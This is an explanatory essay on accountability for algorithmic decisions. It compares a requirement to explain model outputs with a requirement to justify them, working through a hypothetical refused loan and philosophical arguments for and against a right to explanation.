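# Is explainability the right requirement for accountable algorithmic decisions?

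## Opaque decisions and what it means to answer for them

Banks, employers and public agencies use computer models to help decide who gets a loan, a job or a benefit. An *algorithmic decision* is a decision about a person that a model makes or that rests heavily on a model's output. People often cannot follow how these models arrive at their outputs, so many laws and ethical codes require that someone explain them. This requirement is usually called *explainability*, sometimes *explicability*. Its critics argue that an explanation can be true and clear even when the decision is wrong, and that people instead need to be able to judge whether a decision was justified and get it changed if it was not.

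### A refused loan

A hypothetical lender uses a model to score applicants from 0 to 1 and approves anyone who scores 0.50 or above. The two relevant entries in one applicant's file are high debt and a late payment.

| What the file shows | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither entry (a typical applicant) | 0.70 | Approval |
| High debt only | 0.60 | Approval |
| Late payment only | 0.55 | Approval |
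| High debt and a late payment | 0.35 | Refusal |

Together, the two entries lower the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. High debt alone lowers it by 0.10 and a late payment alone by 0.15, so someone with both would score 0.45 if the effects simply added up. The model's actual score for that person is 0.35.

One applicant has both high debt and a late payment on file, scores 0.35 and is refused the loan. The debt is real, but the late payment belongs to someone else. With a correct file, the applicant would have scored 0.60 and got the loan. Yet the model correctly scored the file the lender gave it. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that high debt and a late payment led to the refusal.

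Mistakes of this kind happen. Credit bureaus, the companies that compile borrowing histories, commonly produce "mixed files", credit records that contain other people's information, according to the US advocacy group National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026). In a study reported in 2013, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had consumers dispute the errors they found in their own reports. One in five got at least one report modified, 13% saw their score change, and 5% had errors that might have affected whether they got credit or on what terms. The 5% figure is the relevant one for the loan case, since many of the corrections did not change the score.

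Complaints have since multiplied. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2025) received almost 4.8 million complaints about credit and consumer reporting between January 2024 and June 2025, though a complaint is not a confirmed error. Complaining does not reliably help, either. ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, analysed the federal complaint data in 2026 and found that by October 2025 TransUnion, one of the three big US credit bureaus, was granting relief roughly half as often as before.

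### Why people cannot follow a model

A model is *opaque* when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Jenna Burrell traced opacity to concealment, technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between the model's workings and human understanding. *Data over dialogue* (2025) applies her classification to medicine. Any of these causes could keep the applicant from understanding the score. If the lender keeps the formula secret, a court order to disclose it would solve the problem. If the lender publishes the formula but the applicant cannot read it, a competent adviser would help. But if the computation is so complex that even the engineers who built it cannot explain it in terms a person can grasp, neither disclosure nor advice would help much.

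Whether the lender's model is opaque also depends on who is trying to understand it. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition that a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything relevant to knowing how it works. Müller calls opacity "shallow" when the affected person does not know the reasons for a decision but the institution could find them out. He calls it "standard" when the experts do not know either, and "deep" when no expert could know, whatever effort went into building the system.

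The lender may understand an algorithmic decision little better than the applicant does. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of firms reported using AI. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that the survey covered 118 firms, that outside suppliers accounted for a third of the uses, up from 17% in 2022, and that nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it. Tom Mutton of the Bank told a UK Parliament committee that only 34% of managements felt they fully understood the complexities of their models. These figures are weak evidence about any one lender because they are firms' assessments of themselves and cover all kinds of AI, not credit scoring in particular. If anything, firms are likely to overstate their understanding.

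Researchers disagree about how much of this opacity is unavoidable. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats every system built on neural networks, including large language models, as opaque in practice and in principle. (A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple calculations whose settings come from training on data, not from a programmer.) That claim is too sweeping for small networks. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) pointed out that a long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also noted that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its credit models with logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, and cited interpretability as a reason. In lending, at least, opacity is partly a choice firms make.

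Designers can avoid opacity by building an *interpretable model*, one simple enough for a person to follow. Lipton's strictest test is whether someone could work through every calculation by hand in a reasonable time, and the four-line table above would pass. If the model is too complex for that, a second method can produce a *post hoc explanation* by approximating or probing the model from outside after it has been built. For example, it might indicate that the late payment weighed more heavily than the debt. A *counterfactual explanation* names a change in the inputs that would have changed the result, such as "Without the late payment you would have scored 0.60 and got the loan." It would be equally true to tell the applicant "With ordinary debt you would have scored 0.55 and got the loan," but that would lead them to pay down debt when they need to get their file corrected.

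### Who must answer, and to whom

The applicant is the *decision-subject*, the person the decision is about. The lender is the *decision-maker*, the organisation that uses the model and answers for the result. An overseer, such as a regulator or an auditor, checks how the lender treats its customers as a whole. A court becomes involved if the applicant sues, and the public has a stake in the rules lenders use to grant credit. The model is not a party. Müller observes that an AI system could explain its own reasoning only if it had far more moral autonomy than anyone now credits it with. The aim is to enable the people who use the system to explain the decisions they based on it.

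Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that the concept of accountability had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed defining it narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a *forum*, the person or body to which the actor must answer. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

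Much of what is called accountability fails this test. A lender that posts its scoring formula online is being transparent, but if nobody in particular has to examine the formula, the lender has answered to no one. Consulting customers before adopting the model does not count either, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done. A letter of explanation that the applicant can read but not dispute also falls short. Bovens argues that the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely handing over information.

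He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because some forums, such as ombudsmen, can obtain redress even though they often cannot punish anyone. The consequences may also come from a different body than the one that passed judgement. An applicant can find the lender's answer inadequate but cannot fine the lender or reverse the refusal. The applicant can therefore hold the lender to account only if a regulator, an ombudsman or a court can act on the complaint.

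Forums also differ in what they need to know, so an account that satisfies one may be useless to another. Bovens distinguishes political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums, each with its own criteria, and calls the resulting burden on public bodies the problem of many eyes. In the loan case, the applicant wants to know whose late payment it was. A regulator will care more about how often the lender refuses people it should have accepted, and a court about whether this refusal broke the law.

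The forum also faces what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A bureau supplied the record, a vendor may have built the model, a manager set the threshold at 0.50, and an employee sent the letter. A forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, its head, every member, or each individual in proportion to what he or she did. Treating the lender as the decision-maker takes the first approach. The applicant then does not have to work out who did what, but this approach does not cover the bureau, which is a separate company. Bovens had European public institutions in mind rather than private lenders, but his definition does not depend on that. It requires the decision-maker both to explain and to justify its conduct, and the lender in the invented case can only explain.

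### The principle of explicability and its rival

AI ethics emphasized explanation most. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) gave the requirement its best-known form. The paper compared 47 principles from six documents, issued by bodies that included the engineers' association IEEE and a committee of the British House of Lords. Most of the principles fitted under four headings long familiar from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, and justice. But all six documents also included, in varying terms, a demand that people be able to understand AI decision-making and hold it to account, which none of the four headings covered. The paper therefore added a fifth principle, *explicability*, which combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?").

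They therefore recommended that, where AI systems make socially significant decisions, individuals be able to get a "factual, direct, and clear" explanation of how the decision came about. They also recommended ways of correcting mistakes, including an AI ombudsperson, but expected that any such remedy would probably rely on the framework for intelligibility. Much of the later criticism disputes this assumption that redress depends on explanation.

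Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, collected similar demands from technology companies and advocacy groups. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had called for "intelligible machines", and Google promised systems that would provide "relevant explanations, and appeal". The Public Voice, a campaigning project, asserted a right to know the factors, logic and techniques behind any AI decision about oneself. The Future of Life Institute wanted autonomous systems involved in judicial decisions to provide explanations that a competent human authority could audit. Robbins opposes the principle, but he plausibly suggests that its purpose is to let people accept, disregard, challenge or overrule an algorithm's output because they know why it was produced. He also warns that "transparency" in these codes sometimes means openness about training data, which a lender could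 offer in full and still be unable to explain why it refused a loan.

*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (Adams, 2023) recounts how the European Commission's expert group on AI adopted explicability as a principle in its ethics guidelines. Some bioethicists object that explicability is not a principle in its own right because it matters only as a means to the other four principles. Adams answers that a principle can be mid-level, linking general moral norms to particular decisions. The dispute is partly about the word "principle". More importantly, both sides agree that explicability is worth having for the sake of something else.

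For the sake of what, though? Lipton had put that question to computer scientists two years before *AI4People*. Papers kept declaring models "interpretable", he found, without saying what the word meant or why anyone should want the property. He picked out several aims behind it:

- *Trust*, which might mean confidence that the model performs well, ease with a model one understands, or willingness to hand over control.
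- *Causality*, the hope that a model's associations will suggest real causes for scientists to test.
- *Transferability*, whether the model will still work where conditions differ from those in its training data. One model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. Using it to decide whom to treat would have taken away the very care that kept them alive.
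- *Informativeness*, giving a human decision-maker more to go on than a bare output.
- *Fair and ethical decisions*, for instance assurance that a prediction does not discriminate by race.

These aims call for different evidence. Lipton remarks that if trust just means confidence in performance, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. But accuracy figures offer little assurance that a model doesn't discriminate. For all these aims, people ask for an interpretation when what they care about is missing from the measure engineers use to score the model.

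Lipton also noticed that little of the published work dealt with *contestability*, the extent to which a decision-subject can challenge a decision and get it changed. He suggested that this would require an explanation based on claims that someone could show to be false, and a way to change the decision once they had. A loan applicant can disprove "You paid late in March" if it is false, but has almost nothing to dispute in "Your profile resembles that of borrowers who defaulted."

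A decade later the list of aims looks much the same, but explainability is no longer the only proposed way to meet them. In *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) list four goods that guidelines expect from transparency: fair procedure, trustworthiness, the ability to challenge decisions and the ability to plan around them. They argue that all four are better served by *justifiability*, which they define as an algorithm's ability to provide understanding of why its decision is correct. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, apply the word to the use of a system as a whole. They argue that people can trust a model nobody can explain if it is reliable and there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes benefits and harms. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) defends the older view that the ability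 to explain decisions is what matters in the end. He would keep AI out of roles in which it largely replaces human decision-making and leaves people to check its outputs.

So there are two rival requirements. The first is that decision-makers explain the outputs they rely on. The lender meets it by truthfully reporting that high debt and a late payment lowered the score to 0.35. The second is that people be able to judge whether the decision was justified, which requires that someone be able to discover that the late payment was never the applicant's.

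## Explaining a decision and justifying it

Explaining a decision means describing how the decision-maker or the model reached it. Justifying it means giving reasons why it is acceptable by some stated standard, such as a lending policy, a statute or a principle of fairness. An explanation can be true even if the decision is terrible, but a justification fails if the decision doesn't meet the standard or if the facts it relies on are false.

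*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an imaginary bank whose model estimates each applicant's risk of default. An explanation breaks one applicant's risk into parts: a starting value of 0.4, plus 0.3 for recent defaults and 0.2 for a low income, minus 0.1 for a stable job. The total is 0.8, so the bank refuses the loan. The applicant can check the addition without learning whether the bank ought to refuse people on these grounds. A justification appeals to a norm. In the example, the bank replies that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio is above 45%, that its policy, based on national credit rules, forbids loans above that level, and that the limit exists to keep people out of excessive debt.

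They judge a justification by whether the recipient comes to accept it for good reasons. This test is risky for accountability because people accept bad arguments and reject sound ones, especially when they have just been denied a loan. It is safer to ask whether the reasons are sound, though that leaves open whose standards should count (see "Justification by reasons everyone can accept").

The refusal of the loan can be explained but not justified, since the lender can truthfully report what lowered the score but has no good ground for refusing. A decision can also be justified without being explained. For example, a second applicant might really have high debt and a late payment, while the lender's model is too complex for anyone to follow. The lender can't describe how the model combined the two entries, but it can justify the refusal by showing that both are accurate and that its lending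 policy excludes people who have both.

Explaining how a decision was made can sometimes also justify it. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a survey of AI research which says that a justification has to show what is good about a decision, and may do so by describing how the decision was reached. If a lender uses a short scorecard with defensible rules and correct data, showing the calculation largely justifies the result.

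*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) borrows two terms from the philosophy of science. The context of discovery is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification is how they defend it. Nobody asks a judge to describe what happened in her brain while she was deciding. But Górski would still require a bank to justify its decisions. He compares a bank that buys a score from an outside agency to a judge who hears an expert witness. Polish courts rarely depart from an expert's opinion in practice, yet a judge cannot justify a ruling merely by noting that an expert had settled the matter. A bank should likewise have to set out the facts of the case, the rules that apply and the argument connecting them. The lender in the loan case would fail the first of these requirements.

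### The argument from two kinds of reason

Babic and colleagues base their case against explainability on a distinction from the philosophy of action. A *motivating reason* is the consideration that led an agent to act. A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not the agent acted on it. They give the example of John, who thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the transfusion service will test it. His wish for a free and easy test explains the donation but does not justify it, because he knew he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

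Their argument runs as follows:

1. A good explanation of a decision gives the motivating reasons for it.
2. Post hoc methods cannot supply the motivating reasons behind an opaque model's output.
3. Whether a decision is acceptable depends on the normative reasons for it.
4. People can find and assess normative reasons without knowing how the model reached its output.
5. So people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

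The claim about post hoc methods is partly technical. The best-known tools fit a simple model around a single output after the fact, and Babic and colleagues call the result a rationalisation (the evidence is in "Whether explanations of opaque models are true"). *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) draws on philosophical work on explanation to argue similarly that what people want from explanations is difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems.

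This part of the argument applies to fewer cases than its conclusion suggests. Babic and colleagues favour interpretable models where they work, and object mainly that such models are hard to build for images, free text or health records. Credit scoring often needs nothing so complex, and there is no need to give up on explanation when a lender uses a simple formula.

It is also odd to look for a model's motives. Babic and colleagues themselves say that machines have no readily discernible motivations and "are only useful or not useful". Yet they define a causal reason as the actual reason without which the agent would not have acted, and a version of that test works for a formula. To find out whether it would still have refused a loan if the applicant had not paid late, a lender can delete the late payment and run the model again, without anyone having to understand the computation. So even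 with an opaque model, the lender can get some of what an explanation is supposed to provide, as long as someone knows which entry to test.

That leaves the claim that normative reasons are enough, which Babic and colleagues support mainly with cases.

### The judge, the painkiller and the organ queue

In American federal courts, an appeals judge typically accepts the trial court's findings of fact and asks whether the trial judge made legal errors serious enough to warrant reversing the decision or sending the case back. She reviews the reasons in the written opinion and doesn't try to work out what moved the trial judge, even if she suspects that judge, a former prosecutor, of being soft on the police. Babic and colleagues conclude that whether the decision is justified matters much more than why the judge made it.

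This is persuasive for questions of law. Suppose a judge has to decide whether "navigable waters" in the US Clean Water Act includes wetlands. The strength of the arguments about how wetlands connect to rivers, or what the drafters intended, doesn't depend on whether the judge loves wetlands.

The comparison with an appeal is much less persuasive for questions of fact. An appeal judge can leave the facts alone because each side could already produce evidence and challenge the other's at trial. The loan applicant has had no trial. If a reviewer treated the lender's file as settled, as an appeal court treats the trial record, the late payment would stand and the refusal would look sound. Babic and colleagues admit that the comparison is imperfect for a different reason: an appeal reviews a justification someone has already given, whereas the subject of an algorithmic decision may be asking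 for a first one.

Paracetamol is an example of trust without understanding. People have relied on it for decades to relieve pain, though scientists still do not fully understand how it works. Patients trust it because of clinical trials and because they believe that drug regulators care about safety. The trials justify selling the drug and prescribing it to certain kinds of patients, but they don't show that a pharmacist gave a particular customer the right box. The loan applicant's complaint is likewise about whether a single case was handled correctly. "The argument that tested reliability is enough" covers how far testing can substitute for understanding.

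The third case is a transparent algorithm for managing a queue for donated organs. It weighs legitimate factors properly, except that it cuts a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less. Babic and colleagues use the case to show, correctly, that understanding is not sufficient for trust. Less conveniently for them, it also shows that people could object to the penalty only because they could see it. In an opaque system with the same rule, an auditor would have to think of comparing patients by the colour of their cars, which is unlikely to occur to anyone. Babic and colleagues accept in a footnote that understanding can be enough to destroy trust in an algorithm. Explanations can therefore help people find bad rules, even if a good explanation never justifies a decision.

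Babic and colleagues' longest example concerns Tom, who wants to know why he is so low in the queue for a kidney. The queue has 100 patients. The first fifty are White, aged 51 to 60 and in poor health, and the other fifty are Black, aged 21 to 30 and in good health. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. To judge his place, one would compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his likely years of good life with those of the other patients. One might also insist that race play no part, whatever the consequences. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how his place could be justified.

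They have a strong point against explanation here. Position 57 out of 100 looks unremarkable on its own, and so might a truthful account of how the model scored Tom's file. The problem is visible only in the whole list.

Babic and colleagues then consider a defence of the list. If the hospital had assigned the places by tossing a coin, one could argue that the neutral procedure justified whatever order it produced. They think that whether to judge the process or the outcome depends on the setting. A lottery might be a fair way to distribute scarce vaccines in an emergency but a bad way to allocate kidneys in ordinary times.

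But a defence that relies on the process requires a true account of the process. A fair shuffle would put all fifty White patients ahead of all fifty Black patients about once in 10^29 tries, so Tom would be right to ask for proof that a shuffle took place. Normative reasons alone would not be enough. The hospital would have to show him how it made the list, which means explaining the procedure but not a model's inner calculations.

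Another of their examples shows the problem with looking only at outcomes. A hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as White ones. The policy may be justified if the White patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. The hospital could also switch halfway through to treating the poorest patients first, which might even out the totals but make it unclear what rule it was following. Nobody can tell a sound policy from a bad measurement by the final figures alone, so someone has to find out how the hospital decided whom to treat.

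### Justifying a system and justifying one decision

Babic and colleagues define justifiability in terms of the expected benefits and harms of using a system. They also say that what matters to people in Tom's position is a right to a justification. But Tom is asking about his own place in the queue, and justifying that is different from justifying the use of the system.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish explaining a decision from justifying it. They use "justification" only for whether an organisation may use a model at all, a question that concerns everyone the model might affect. Justification is partly epistemic, because the model must be reliable, and partly moral, because, for instance, it must treat groups fairly and a public body must use it legitimately. Developers and decision-makers bear the burden of proof. Experts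 test and monitor the model, and the public is entitled to an assurance that they have done so. Challenging an individual result is a separate process, and there the person affected has to find the error.

A system can pass this test and still produce unjustified decisions. Suppose that 2 in every 100 of the lender's refusals rest on someone else's debts or missed payments. If every alternative made more mistakes, the lender might have a good case for using the model, but it would have no case for those two refusals, however sound the other 98 were. The "expected" harms that Babic and colleagues refer to already include some people like the applicant.

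According to Huang and Grote, Dishaw (2025) takes the opposing view in *The right to justification* that justifying an algorithmic decision requires conveying the reasons for that particular decision. They also list Dishaw among the philosophers who think that people's interest in being able to speak up for themselves is too weak a basis for a right to explanation, and who look for a more fundamental one.

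Dishaw's requirement fits the loan case better, but "the reasons for that particular decision" is ambiguous. It could mean the reasons that produced the decision, in which case the requirement again demands an explanation, which an opaque model may be unable to provide. It could also mean the reasons that support the decision. A lender using an opaque model could then meet the requirement, but an employee would have to open the applicant's file and check that the reasons apply. Under either reading, figures about the model's overall performance are not enough.

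Babic and colleagues seem to accept some of this in practice. They would not ask for a justification of every prediction in high-speed financial trading, but they think justification is especially important where a decision allocates something scarce, such as medical care. For cases in between, they suggest that people could apply for a justification, much as litigants apply for an appeal. Applying for one only makes sense if the justification is about the individual.

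In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified individual decision that a check of the whole system had missed, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. That is an empirical claim. The errors in credit files described earlier give some reason to doubt that unjustified refusals are rare, but they are weaker evidence that only an explanation could catch them. The applicant would have spotted the false late payment if the lender had said "you paid late", but a copy of the credit file would have worked just as well.

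### Good reasons found afterwards

The most serious objection to relying on normative reasons is that a decision-maker can come up with them after making the decision. A lender could refuse someone for a bad reason, then look through the file for a respectable one and put that in the letter. Reviewers who judge only the stated reasons would miss the pretext.

Babic and colleagues do not object to justifications produced after the event, and they admit that decision-makers can produce false ones. They argue that having to give reasons still checks power because it commits the decision-maker to a statement that others can examine, just as a prosecutor has to say what the defendant did and show that it was a crime. They add that an account is a worse justification to the extent that it misleads. This argument works well against lies and weak excuses, but less well when every stated reason is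 true and relevant.

In a slightly different version of the loan case, the applicant has high debt and no late payments, which should give a score of 0.60, but the model subtracts 0.25 because of the applicant's race. The score is now 0.35, and the lender sends a letter saying it refused the loan because of high debt. The debt is real and a legitimate concern for a lender, so a reviewer who saw only the letter would find nothing wrong.

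Babic and colleagues allow an exception, in a footnote, to the rule that reviewers should ignore motives. If an appeal judge had evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe, they write, "that would be relevant". They call such exceptions extreme. But it is unclear why a bribe should matter if what counts is the quality of the reasons, since the bribe doesn't make the written opinion any worse.

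One possible answer is that an appeal judge defers to the trial judge on things she cannot check herself, such as whether a witness seemed honest, and she can defer only while she believes the trial judge was trying to get it right. Another is that the losing side was owed honest consideration and did not get it, however good the opinion was. *What we owe to decision-subjects*, by Behrends, Basl and Grant, defends a view of this second kind. It argues that decision-makers owe *duties of consideration* to the people they decide about, that automated systems sometimes violate these duties, and that such violations weigh heavily against using opaque systems.

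Both answers apply to much more than bribery. A reviewer who trusts a lender's score because she cannot recompute it is deferring, as the appeal judge does, and she has no reason to defer if race lowered the score. If the lender marked an applicant down for race, the applicant has not had honest consideration either. There is little reason to think improper influences are as rare in models as bribes are among judges. A model trained on past loans will use whatever helps predict repayment, which can include an address that is a proxy for race. If the bribe is relevant, so is any other factor that should not have influenced the decision, and that makes the exception too broad to leave in a footnote.

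This does not mean that the lender must explain its model. In the race example, a regulator could compare people with the same debt and find that others scored 0.60 and got their loans. That would show that high debt alone was not enough for a refusal by the lender's own standard, so the stated reason would not justify the decision. But the comparison requires the records of many applicants, which the person refused does not have. It also becomes less reliable as files get longer and fewer applicants are alike. At that point, a faithful account of what drove the score might be the only evidence left.

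The original case, with the false late payment, is different because it involves no pretext. The lender believes the entry and states it openly. Babic and colleagues' theory handles this correctly. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, they describe normative reasons as objective, meaning independent of anyone's state of mind. A payment that the applicant never missed is no reason to refuse them, so the refusal was unjustified whatever the lender believed. But the method of review they recommend by analogy would fail here, because the reviewer assesses the stated reasons and takes the facts as given.

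Once someone establishes that the entry is false, the lender can remove it and rerun the model. The new score is 0.60, so the lender can no longer justify the refusal. If the corrected file had still scored below 0.50, the lender could have defended the refusal on the remaining facts, though on Behrends and colleagues' view the applicant might still have a complaint about how the lender reached it. Rerunning the model is less conclusive about race, because deleting the entry for race leaves the address in place.

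Explaining a decision and justifying it both depend on what the lender has kept. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) distinguishes the evidence of how a decision was made from the rule and the authority that make it valid, and points out that nobody can contest an input that was never recorded. If the file contained only the words "late payment", the lender could still explain the score truthfully. But to show that the payment was someone else's, the applicant would need to know the name on the account and which company reported the late payment.

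## The argument for a right to explanation

A loan applicant may have good reason to want an explanation even if the lender has no duty to give one. Much of the debate about whether such a duty exists responds to the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who argued in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people have a moral right to explanations from institutions with power over their lives.

Her model of an opaque institution is the court in Kafka's novel *The Trial*. The authorities arrest Josef K. on his thirtieth birthday and execute him on the eve of his thirty-first, without ever telling him the charge or the rules of procedure. He could not have stayed out of trouble by obeying the rules, because citizens do not know them, and he cannot prove his innocence, because he does not know the charge.

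Her real example comes from Washington, D.C. In 2009, only 8% of the city's eighth graders were performing at grade level in mathematics, and the city introduced IMPACT, a model for evaluating teachers, to help decide whom to fire. Mathematica Policy Research had developed the model, which was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher in the city, asked how it could justify judging people by "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

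### The argument step by step

Vredenburgh argues as follows:

1. People have a right to limit a decision-maker's discretion if the limit protects a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and has a tolerable cost.
2. In hierarchical institutions that people cannot avoid, informed self-advocacy is a weighty and widespread interest.
3. Opaque rules and models threaten that interest.
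4. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives would.
5. Decision-makers can provide these explanations at a tolerable cost.
6. So people have a right to explanations from decision-makers in such institutions.

The account of rights comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this view, a burden is tolerable if nobody could reasonably reject an arrangement that imposed it. Defenders of the right must therefore show more than that explanations are valuable, because a critic can accept this and still defeat the right by finding a better protection or an unacceptable burden. Most of the objections try to do one or the other.

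For *informed self-advocacy*, people need to be able to tell decision-makers what their interests are, plan around the rules, and get mistakes and unfair treatment put right. A Washington teacher with all these abilities could have objected to the measure before the city adopted it, changed her teaching to meet it, and challenged an incorrect rating. The abilities also depend on each other. As Vredenburgh points out, it makes little sense to spend years working towards a qualification if a clerical error could wipe it out and nobody would correct it. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen 2022) makes a related case that opaque algorithms can stop people from shaping their lives according to their own goals.

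Vredenburgh limits the right to hierarchical institutions because a few people in them make rules for many others, often without knowing much about how those others live. She also limits it to institutions people cannot avoid, since people can leave a voluntary one, such as a chess club, if its rules baffle them. Private organisations can count as unavoidable if they distribute goods that people can hardly do without. A lender is a plausible example, though how plausible depends on the society. Where incomes are very unequal, she notes, poorer people may need credit to get an education, so mistakes in loan applications matter more. If the government made banks use several different scoring models, a refusal under one of them would matter less, and the bank would owe a less personal explanation.

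### What decision-makers would owe

Vredenburgh's right to explanation requires knowledge only of the high-level rules that connect inputs to outputs. Following the philosopher Kathleen Creel, she distinguishes this from knowing how the code carries out those rules and from knowing how the program produced one particular output. Her right requires decision-makers to explain the high-level rules in two ways.

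A *rule-based normative explanation* states a rule and the main reasons for it, or the reasons why applying it to a particular person was appropriate. People need such explanations to comment on rules and challenge decisions. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission sought public comments on repealing net neutrality. If it had asked only whether internet providers should have to treat all data equally, many people would not have understood the question, and few would have known what to consider when answering. US agencies therefore have to publish an explanation of why a proposed rule is needed, their authority to make it and their reasons for it.

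A *rule-based causal explanation* describes what people would generally have to do to get the result they want. For a loan, it would cover what makes borrowers likely to repay and which of those things the lender's rules favour, rather than the history of one score. Vredenburgh prefers general causes partly because they discourage people from gaming the rules. A university that knows only that a ranking counts recreational facilities, for example, can build a gym without making its students any better off.

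Earlier sections called this kind of normative explanation a justification, so Vredenburgh's right to explanation is largely a right to justification. She also agrees with Babic and colleagues that accountability does not usually require uncovering the motivating reasons behind a decision, so the two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, likewise argue that current methods focus on describing the system, when the people it affects also need to be told why its results are acceptable.

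Under Vredenburgh's proposal, the lender would have to tell the applicant something like "We refuse people who have both high debt and a late payment, because they default much more often." The applicant, who has never paid late, would see at once that the rule does not fit. As evidence that general rules can expose individual mistakes, Vredenburgh cites an Australian government algorithm for detecting welfare overpayments. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned about 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the fortnights when they had no work and properly claimed benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show that their debt notices were wrong without being told how the algorithm had handled their case.

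This works when one crude rule causes most of the harm. If the lender's model used two hundred entries, a high-level summary would probably leave out the one that mattered to this applicant. Buijsman raises this problem for proposals to publish a system's goals, performance, biases and arrangements for oversight. He argues that such information lets people protest against the use of the system as a whole, but that they would still struggle to challenge an individual decision. Vredenburgh's proposal avoids the problem only if the lender has to say why the rule applied to this applicant, which means naming the late payment. Her text allows that reading, but when she discusses costs she stresses how little decision-makers would need to know about individual cases.

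### Whether algorithms deserve special treatment

Karlan and Kugelberg object that defenders of a right to explanation demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for similar decisions in social and natural science policy. For example, a planning authority might refuse building permits based on a flood model that few residents could follow, but hardly anyone proposes a special right to an explanation of the model.

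This objection does no damage to Vredenburgh's claim about the interest at stake, because that claim is not about algorithms. Kafka's court has no computers, and she says explicitly that the right applies to any institution whose fairness and legitimacy depend on informed self-advocacy. If the planning authority is such an institution, it owes residents its rules and reasons too. The objection is more of a threat to laws that cover automated decisions and exempt equally baffling human ones. (Whether machines should meet a higher standard than people is a matter for "The argument that tested reliability is enough".)

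However, extending the right to human decisions makes it much more demanding. Taylor argues that taking the case for explanations seriously would mean scrutinising institutions far more closely than anyone ever scrutinised actuaries or bank managers, and overhauling banking, medicine, education, policing and much else. Taylor accepts that a reform can be right even if it is hard to carry out, but concludes that the case for this one would have to be very strong.

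Vredenburgh answers that institutions already bear similar burdens. British guidance on workplace discipline, for instance, calls for clear rules and a record of the reasons for any action taken. This is decent evidence that employers can manage to state rules and keep records, but it doesn't show how burdensome it would be to explain a complex model or help people understand the explanation.

### Whether anything else would work as well

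Evidence that something has gone wrong is often easier to provide than an explanation, and might serve people just as well. Vredenburgh considers the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified for all of them, but every application included a personality test and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. With only the colour of the score as evidence, his father complained of discrimination to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles such complaints.

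But Behm's father was a retired lawyer. Vredenburgh argues that most people in Behm's position would not have realised they had grounds for a complaint. Similarly, some employers use credit scores as a proxy for trustworthiness. An applicant who learns that she was rejected because of her credit score is unlikely to know what the employer inferred from it, let alone that it is a doubtful guide to character.

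The Behm case is better evidence that rejected applicants need lawyers than that they need explanations. Behm differed from the others because he had a lawyer in the family, who needed only one piece of evidence to challenge the rejection. The credit-score case is a stronger argument for explanations, because even a good lawyer cannot easily rebut a reason that the employer has never stated.

Karlan and Kugelberg dispute the claim of necessity more broadly. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that in most cases such a right is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it.

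They are right about factual errors such as the false late payment, which the applicant could have found in the credit file. But the applicant could not learn from the file what to do to get a loan next year. Nor would it help someone whose file was accurate but who thought the lender was wrong to count a single late payment so heavily. Buijsman similarly argues that people can correct data if they know which data the decision-maker used, but cannot rebut its reasoning without knowing what it was. So people don't need explanations to correct facts, but the argument that they need them to plan and to challenge the rules themselves still stands.

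Explanations still matter when people have other protections. Vredenburgh describes the right to explanation as one of a package of protections. People who are refused a state benefit need an appeals process to act on an explanation, and that process is of little use to them if they cannot tell whether they have grounds to appeal.

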